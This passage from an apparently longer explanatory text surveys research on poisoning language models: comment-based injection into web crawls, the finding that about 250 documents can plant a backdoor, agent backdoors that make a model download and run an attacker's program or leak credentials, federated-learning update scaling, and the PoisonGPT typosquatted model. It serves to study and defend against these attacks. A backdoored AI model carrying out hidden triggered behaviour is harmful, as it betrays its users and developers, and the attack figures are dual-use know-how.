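Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but it is now a tiny part of most pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. About 97% of its documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which has no moderators and no trusted original version to check against.

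An attacker can put text on many of these pages by leaving a comment. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely such a comment is to reach the training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. When they inserted question-and-answer pairs in place of real comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Only 5.5% of those pages then passed Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the overall chance:

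> 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to plant a backdoor in an earlier experiment. But the 0.13% includes pages without a comment section. If the attacker skipped those, the same figures imply a success rate of about 4%, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments. In practice it would take more, since Graf and colleagues tested only simulated pages and real sites may block automated comments. An attacker can't use advertisements, because a browser loads their text through scripts that Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

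Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text would change a model. They pretrained small language models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, on data that included claims favouring one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the promoted company. They trained the assistant versions further on clean examples.

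| Largest model | No poison | Poison in 0.001% of tokens | Poison in 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| After fine-tuning as an assistant | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The poison clearly affected the pretrained model, but most of the effect disappeared after the model was turned into an assistant. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. This is somewhat reassuring, although all the models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and a preference between brands may fade more easily than other planted behaviours.

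### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on this data were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the clean version.

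The poisoned models still did as well as the clean ones on the public benchmarks researchers routinely use to evaluate medical language models. A developer relying on those scores would have had no reason to suspect the data, just as tests on clean images did not reveal the BadNets backdoor.

The experiment measured the effects of misinformation already in the dataset, not whether an outsider could get it past a developer's filters. Alber and colleagues show in their supplementary material that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed's collections of biomedical papers and abstracts. Someone who posts a false web page can't change those papers and would have to rely on the less carefully controlled parts of the dataset.

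As a defence, Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers rather than its training data. Their program compares medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines recall R (the share of harmful content that the program catches) with precision P (the share of flagged content that really is harmful):

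> F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The program's recall of 0.919 and F1 score of 0.857 imply a precision of about 0.80, so about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm, and it missed about 8% of the harmful content. It also leaves the poison in the model, so it protects users only if someone runs it on every answer and keeps the database up to date.

### False pages in a chatbot's search results

A false web page can also influence a chatbot without entering its training data. Many chatbots answer a user's question by searching the web and using the pages they find, which is called retrieval. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the chatbot can no longer draw on the page once it disappears from the search results, whereas anything the model learned in training remains.

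People often confuse poisoning a model's training data with planting false content that a chatbot retrieves when it answers a question. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech reporters, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page, because developers don't normally collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day.

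The same confusion affects accounts of the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network used about 150 domains and targeted 49 countries, according to a report by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

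The American Sunlight Project named this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). But in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. The number of articles shows that somebody is publishing on a large scale, but it is weak evidence of their motive.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots audited by NewsGuard repeated false claims from the Moscow-based network 33% of the time. It described the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy cited the same audit in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, but stated that the network's content had entered the training data. A false claim in a chatbot's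 answer is not enough to establish that the network's content was in its training data.

A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. On 22 April 2025, researchers put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

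The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts meant to get around safety filters, and for counting answers as failures when they mentioned a false claim only to debunk it. These choices could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. But the two studies used different chatbots and questions, so the lower figure doesn't show how often NewsGuard's ten chatbots would have failed under fairer scoring. The 5% figure is also an average, and Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

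They also suggested that the citations resulted from what they call data voids, topics on which a search finds mostly poor sources, rather than from grooming. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as those making detailed claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Reputable outlets had written little about these claims. If grooming had worked, they argued, Pravda sites would have appeared in answers to many kinds of questions.

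This argument counts against the idea that propaganda has broadly corrupted the chatbots, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. A propagandist could choose obscure subjects because few other sources cover them. An article in Lawfare describes how disinformation can exploit data voids in this way, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create voids on purpose. They also call their study preliminary and say they could not fully rule out that the models invented some of the false answers.

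There is direct evidence that chatbots sometimes retrieve and cite Pravda sites, mostly on obscure questions, but neither audit establishes whether the sites have influenced models through their training data. Millions of the articles are online, so some may well have entered a pretraining dataset, but to measure any effect, researchers would have to find them there and compare models trained with and without them. Testing a chatbot with its web search switched off would be a useful first step, though the chatbot might have learned a false claim from another source.

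### The Poison Fountain campaign

In January 2026, a group calling its project Poison Fountain openly invited people to sabotage AI training. Futurism reported that the group wanted web crawlers to collect false data that would damage the models trained on it. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the organisers asked website owners to link to pages prepared with false or harmful information. Futurism wrote that the group's members work for major US AI companies, but this claim rests on a source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site.

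Unlike the hot-dog page, Poison Fountain is explicitly aimed at training. Its launch showed that some people want to poison models and had found a way to distribute the material, but it did not show that any developer had trained on the material or that any model had become worse. If a chatbot repeated a claim from one of the pages, it might again have retrieved the page rather than learned the claim in training.

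Filters would probably remove much of the material, judging by what happened to the simulated comments in Graf and colleagues' study. Developers can also block pages once they know where they are. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from unnatural poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they tested. Plausible falsehoods would therefore be more likely than gibberish to survive the rewriting.

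Poison Fountain also aims to make models worse in general. This is harder to do to a large model than planting a single backdoor, and easier for the developer to notice. In an online discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, one commenter argued that many recent improvements come from reinforcement learning and from changes in how models run, which poisoned web pages would not affect. Poisoned pages could still harm the pretrained model underneath, but a developer who noticed the damage could go back to an older, cleaner copy of the web.

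## How many poisoned documents corrupt a language model

Graf and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from an experiment that Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the researchers on that experiment worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute or Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

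Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. This assumption makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens for each weight, so a model with 600 million weights gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion weights gets 260 billion. If a poisoned document contains 1,680 tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data takes about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one.

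The percentage of poisoned data is the right measure for some models. The five planted messages that moved the spam filter's boundary by 1.5 would have moved it by only about 0.02 among 1,000 legitimate ones, because the filter averages all the scores. But a neural network can learn a backdoor as a separate rule, as the BadNets networks did. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them may do little to weaken that rule. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn.

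### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, which gave 72 models.

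The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. Anthropic suggests an attacker could put such a trigger on certain websites to make chatbots unusable when they read those sites. The researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

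They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considers unlikely:

> perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

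With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, the poisoned share was tiny:

> 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
>
> 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion training tokens
>
> 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data, about 22 times as large a share. Yet it was slightly harder to poison, when it should have been much easier if the share had determined success. With 250 documents, its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the larger models, according to Anthropic's published charts. The backdoor also appeared later in training, after roughly 190 poisoned documents, compared with about 140 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the curves for all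 four sizes largely overlapped.

The researchers tried only three amounts, so they can place the threshold in this setting only between 100 and 250 documents. Anthropic also points out that attackers were already limited less by the number of documents they needed than by the difficulty of getting any particular document into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This is true of an attacker with a guaranteed route, but the outsiders described in the previous section have to try many pages and hope that some get through, so needing 250 documents instead of 155,000 makes a large difference to them.

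### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Training models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-weight version from its halfway point, with poisoned examples mixed in. The backdoor in these tests made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

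The arrangement of the poisoned examples mattered somewhat. A model adjusts its weights after each batch of examples, and packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each of them less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In one test with entirely poisoned batches and a low learning rate, which makes each adjustment small, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, so 250 is not a universal threshold even for simple backdoors.

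They also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta. The model learned to refuse harmful requests but comply with them when the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make that model switch to German in more than 80% of triggered tests, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

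For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted this formula to the results:

> attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for k shows that increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five poisoned examples, whatever success rate the attacker wants. This is why the paper's title says "near-constant". Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same measurements, so this one can't be relied on to predict results for much larger datasets.

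The learning rate made more difference than the amount of clean data. Reducing it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. An outsider who plants documents can't control the learning rate and usually won't know it.

### Whether backdoors survive post-training

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but they ran a small simulation on the German backdoors by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia the fine-tuning reduced it to close to zero.

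This simulation favoured the defender, because the new examples taught the model the opposite of what the attacker had planted. A real developer doesn't know which behaviour to train against. But real post-training is much longer and uses more varied examples.

Earlier evidence was mixed. In the best-known study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model to behave badly only in certain circumstances, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year. The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. But an outsider who posts web pages can't fine-tune the model. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned pretraining data instead, and found that backdoors that made the model produce gibberish survived later training, but those meant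 to unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives a complete training process. The researchers built command-line agents, which carry out users' requests by writing commands for the computer to run. The backdoor made the agent write a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. This is much more serious than a backdoor that produces gibberish, because the attacker could change the program at any time without tampering with the model again.

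The researchers pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the designs of Qwen3, a family of open models. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web text. In the main experiment, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents.

All the later training data was clean. The models first trained on about 144,000 examples of command-line tasks, general instructions and safe answers. They then trained on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model towards the better answers without a separate reward model. Finally, they trained on 200 command-line tasks through reinforcement learning, with rewards for commands that a program could verify as correct.

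### Stating a rule and showing an example

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstration poison is an imitation conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. Declaration poison states in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for that command, as technical documentation might describe a routine step.

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, even though demonstrations resemble what the agent will later see. In the model with 4 billion weights, after all the clean training, declarations had a success rate of 92.7% with one type of trigger, while demonstrations had 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but not something the model has learned as a fact. They did not test this explanation directly. If it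 is right, developers can't protect themselves just by removing text that looks like a chatbot conversation.

The researchers also compared two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is a string that almost never appears in normal text, so the attacker has to show it to the agent later, for instance on a web page. An ordinary trigger occurs naturally in the target's work. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a particular company's name, which would already be on that company's computers. The backdoor worked just as well on paths of this kind that were not in the poisoned data.

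The table shows the results for declaration poison after all the clean training. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
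| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

In the headline figures of 92.7% and 10.5%, a prompt counts as a success if the agent wrote the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that this is appropriate because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That makes sense for an ordinary trigger on a company's own machines, but the single-attempt figure of 1.8% is a better guide for an attacker who has one chance to show an agent a rare trigger.

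The two measures also show that the rare trigger worked on only some prompts. In the most successful of the three runs with 4 billion weights, the rare trigger worked in 4.0% of single attempts. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would have been:

> 1 − (1 − 0.04)³² ≈ 73%

The measured figure was 20.0%, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts. Repeating the other prompts would have done little to help the attacker.

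The test prompts may explain part of the gap between the triggers. The prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set up software, a task in which downloading and running a program is a natural step. For the rare trigger, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. Models trained without poison never wrote the harmful command on either set, so the poison caused the behaviour. But Hu and colleagues report no control that uses the same setup requests with another company's file paths, so it is unclear how precisely the backdoor was tied to the company's name.

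Clean training did little to weaken the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents wrote the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did about as well as clean models on standard tests, so, as with BadNets, those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

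### Survival at lower poison rates

The results were much weaker with less poison. Hu and colleagues trained the largest model once on each smaller amount of declaration poison with the rare trigger. With 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of the data), at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500 (0.0005%), at least one succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, but only 0.07% of single attempts succeeded. This was the lowest poison rate at which any of the backdoor survived. The researchers attribute the slightly higher result with less poison to chance.

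Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers but not every combination. The success rate was zero in all five, both after the first stage of post-training and at the end. They give no earlier measurement for these runs, so the models may have learned the backdoor and lost it, or never learned it.

This may seem to contradict the success of 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

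| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish | A specific harmful command |
| Time of the main test | After pretraining | After pretraining and post-training |
| Average length of a poisoned document | 1,680 tokens | About 200 tokens |
| Fewest documents with a measured effect | 250 (420,000 tokens) | 2,500 (about 500,000 tokens) |

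Because the documents in the agent experiment were shorter, 2,500 of them contained only slightly more text than 250 in the gibberish experiment. Yet the gibberish backdoor worked reliably, while the agent backdoor barely worked. The agent had to learn a more specific behaviour and keep it through further training, and the experiments can't show how much each of these contributed to the difference.

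Hu and colleagues' main experiment also can't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters, because all three models trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text. It does isolate the effect of model size, and the larger models kept more of the backdoor. Hu and colleagues describe the earlier study by Souly and colleagues as showing that pretraining backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues say explicitly that they had not assessed this under realistic conditions.

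Neither experiment shows that an outsider could put a backdoor into a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. Such models are much larger than 13 billion weights and go through longer post-training. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and neither experiment tested its effect. In both cases the researchers put the poison straight into the training data, so it never had to pass a developer's filters.

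Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rates rose with model size in their tests. But they tested only three sizes, and success rates across their runs at 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend in their brand-preference experiment. After clean fine-tuning, their model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A general preference and a response to a specific trigger may behave differently, so a trend in one is a poor basis for predicting the other.

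### Later tests of the count rule

Several groups have since tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, mostly in fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model 161 times. Their backdoor made an agent send the user's credentials to the attacker while it carried out the requested task. They varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples independently and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of tests with the trigger.

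The number of poisoned examples predicted whether an attack succeeded, but their share of the data had no consistent relationship with success. The threshold was higher than in the earlier fine-tuning tests. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only about fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' tests, so these results support the count rule over a much narrower range.

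Chance also mattered near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and settings produced success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which models had learned the backdoor.

Clean examples could help the attacker by teaching the model when to behave normally. When they were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the planted behaviour in no more than 2% of tests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 met that threshold. An attacker therefore needs enough clean data alongside the poisoned examples, and a web-scale dataset contains plenty.

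*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks that make a model reveal its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack stayed about as effective when the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that adding clean data can increase the effect of poison. That result comes from an unusual setting in which models picked up a tendency to answer in German by training on sequences of numbers. Adding general instructions to the clean number sequences weakened the effect, and using only general instructions as the clean data removed it.

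Other results don't fit any simple rule about model size. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested backdoors with several goals in models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. A backdoor that slanted the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed at 7 and 70 billion. One that caused wrong classifications worked at most sizes, but in no more than 15% of tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The models came from different families, so differences in training may explain these results as much as size does. An attacker who doesn't know the target model would find it hard to predict whether a backdoor would work.

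The count rule also concerns backdoors, not general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses the poison rate to analyze how gibberish and foreign-language text affect a model's overall performance. In that setting, clean and poisoned text compete to shape the same predictions. The figure of 250 documents is therefore little evidence that a campaign to make models worse in general, such as Poison Fountain, could succeed with so few.

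### Filtering the training data

If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, a filter makes the attack more expensive without making it impossible. Suppose the attacker needs n documents in the final dataset and the filter removes a share r of the poison. The attacker then has to get this many documents as far as the filter:

> n ÷ (1 − r)

If an attack takes 250 poisoned documents and a filter removes 99% of them, the attacker has to plant 25,000 for enough to get through. The developer has to catch almost all of the poisoned documents. If an attack instead required a fixed percentage of the training data, the same filter would stop most attacks on large models.

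Ordinary quality filters reject most pages whether or not they contain poison. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, not far below the 7.2% for pages with their natural comments. An attacker could run the same public filters in advance and choose pages and wording that pass.

Filters built to find poison can do better if the poison has an obvious pattern. A run of random tokens is easy to spot, and a developer could search for imitation conversations. Declaration poison should be harder to catch because it reads like normal technical writing, and a trigger made of ordinary text contains no strange string for a filter to find. These difficulties are reasonable to expect, but Hu and colleagues did not test them by running their poison through any filters.

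*Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues that poisoned fine-tuning data can survive such defences. The paper describes a classifier trained to sort examples into clean text and four known kinds of poison. It was right only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, even though it had seen thousands of examples of each kind. A developer facing an unknown attacker would not have those examples.

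Hu and colleagues also recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. Developers can do this without identifying the poisoned documents, but it shrinks the dataset and excludes a lot of harmless writing.

### Rewriting the training text

A developer can have a language model rewrite all the training documents instead of deciding which ones to remove. Rewriting may drop the trigger or the harmful response before the developer trains a model on them. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this in *Be Kind, Rewrite* on fine-tuning data for four models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, using five kinds of backdoor attack.

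For each training example, the program finds similar examples in a collection known to be harmless. It gives these to the rewriting model along with the original, to show what a safe version looks like. This lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples lowered it to 40.2%. Four defences that changed how the model trained or generated its answers left it between 49.0% and 71.5%.

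Rewriting was the best defence on average in this comparison, but nearly a third of the attacks still worked. The share that worked ranged from 16.5% for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to 44.6% for a Llama model with 8 billion. Halloran and Bhatt prove, under their assumptions, that the harmless examples make a safe rewrite more likely, but not how much more likely.

Rewriting the fine-tuning data added a modest amount of time. In one test, the whole process took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7. Rewriting an entire pretraining dataset would be a much larger job, and Halloran and Bhatt did not try it. They also did not test declaration poison, which may be difficult for this defence because the attack lies in the document's meaning, which a good rewrite preserves. Consistent with this, Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept most false claims.

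### Further training on clean data

Developers can train a model further on clean data without knowing what the poison is, and they do this anyway, but it has the least consistent results of the three defences. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they put the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. But the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived five passes over a larger clean dataset and then two more stages of training.

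The subject of the clean data may explain some of this. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and found that clean DPO training switched the backdoor off. Hu and colleagues drew their DPO data from the same collection of safety preferences, but training on it made almost no difference to their agents. Examples of safe and unsafe answers correct a model that has learned to comply with harmful requests, but they have much less to do with which command an agent should run when it sees a certain file path.

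Training on closely related tasks can also fail to fully remove a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), training on 5,000 clean examples of agents solving programming tasks reduced a planted backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights, and to 49% in one with 3 billion. A backdoor designed to last kept success rates of 80% and 74%. Some of the planted behaviour also remained after reinforcement learning. The researchers planted these backdoors through fine-tuning, so an outsider who can only post web pages might not be able to make one this durable.

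If clean training doesn't fully remove a backdoor, developers can still scan the finished model for signs of tampering. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, limiting what the agent may access, and requiring a person's approval for risky operations. Developers can use these safeguards without knowing the trigger or the poisoned documents, because the agent has to issue a harmful command before it can do damage. The safeguards don't protect against a backdoor that only slants what a chatbot tells its users.

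## Changing a model's weights directly

Attackers who can change a model's weights don't have to get poisoned text past a filter or hope that the model learns from it. But they need more access than posting a web page, which anyone can do. They must contribute to the training, publish copies of the model, or work where the developer stores the weights. Federated learning gives strangers this access by design, because every participant sends updates to the shared model's weights.

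### One update among many

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, use the example of phone keyboards that learn to predict the next word. The users' messages stay on the phones. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of phones, and each sends back an update, which is the difference between its newly trained weights and the old ones. The server then averages the updates:

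> new weight = old weight + (sum of the updates ÷ number of participants)

Suppose one weight stands at 0.50, there are ten participants, and an attacker wants the weight to be 0.90. If the other nine send no change and the attacker sends the desired change of 0.40, the averaging reduces it to 0.04. The attacker therefore sends an update ten times as large:

> 0.50 + (4.00 + 9 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.90

Late in training, the changes that real participants send mostly reflect the habits of individual users and largely cancel out. The attacker can scale up the changes to all the weights in the same way, so that the shared model becomes nearly identical to one the attacker has trained privately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

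The attack was tested on an image classifier with 100 simulated participants and on a word predictor with about 83,000, each training on one Reddit user's posts. The image backdoor made the model classify cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. The text backdoor made it complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker had chosen, such as a brand name. A single malicious update raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting the model's normal accuracy. Training on bad examples without scaling up the update did not plant the backdoor in one round.

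The backdoor gradually faded as the other participants continued training, although even a weak one lasted more than 20 rounds. An attacker who controls more phones takes part more often and can keep renewing it. In the word-prediction test, eight malicious participants were enough for an average success rate of 50%. The paper gives two figures for how many participants data poisoning would have needed, 400 in its introduction and 2.5% of all participants, or about 2,100, in its results section. Even the lower figure is 50 times as many.

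### Capping and screening the updates

A server can limit the damage by capping the size of each update. With a cap of 0.10 in the example, the attacker's 4.00 counts as 0.10, so the weight moves by only 0.01, to 0.51. Reaching 0.90 would take 40 such rounds, and the other participants' updates might undo some of the change.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a cap on the overall size of an update rather than on each weight, and the server also added some random noise to the average. When the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round, the attack still worked for some sentences. Tighter caps and more noise stopped it but made the model much less accurate, because they also interfere with honest updates.

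Taking the median instead of the average would defeat the attack in the example, since the median of one 4.00 and nine zeros is zero. But it also discards what the model could learn from unusual users. With no attacker, switching to the median reduced the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

Another proposed defence, Krum, uses only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this made the attack easier. Ordinary users' updates vary widely because people write about different things. An attacker with several phones can send a cluster of similar updates close to the current model, so Krum is likely to pick one of them, and the attacker doesn't have to scale it up.

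The server could also look for suspicious updates, but this can conflict with keeping users' data confidential. An update can reveal what a user typed, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result. The server then can't inspect individual updates for signs of an attack. Even without secure aggregation, an attacker who knows how the server screens updates can train the malicious model so that its update passes.

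Newer defences try to save the useful part of a suspicious update. In *FedSurrogate* (2026), the server replaces the layers most likely to carry a backdoor with the same layers from a trusted participant and keeps the rest. The server has to compare individual updates to do this, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

Model replacement may also be less dangerous in practice than in these experiments. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic, because it assumes a more powerful attacker. The paper describes an attack by a group of participants who send modest poisoned updates over many rounds as more plausible.

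### PoisonGPT and the missing letter

Most people who run an open language model download it as a finished file, so an attacker can edit the file and publish the altered copy. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security demonstrated this on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published method for changing a single fact in a model. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon, but answered other questions normally.

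They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of "EleutherAI". Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload files under the correct name, so the trick depended on users overlooking the missing "h".

As with BadNets, a standard test did not reveal the change. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%, since the benchmark has no questions about who landed on the moon.

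PoisonGPT was a mild demonstration. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that the model was not from the real EleutherAI and was only for research. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security announced what it had done. The database also records Huynh's statement that the company had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned that it would upload the model. Mithril Security was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, so it had an interest in presenting altered models as hard to detect by other means.

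### Lazarus and the inactive neurons

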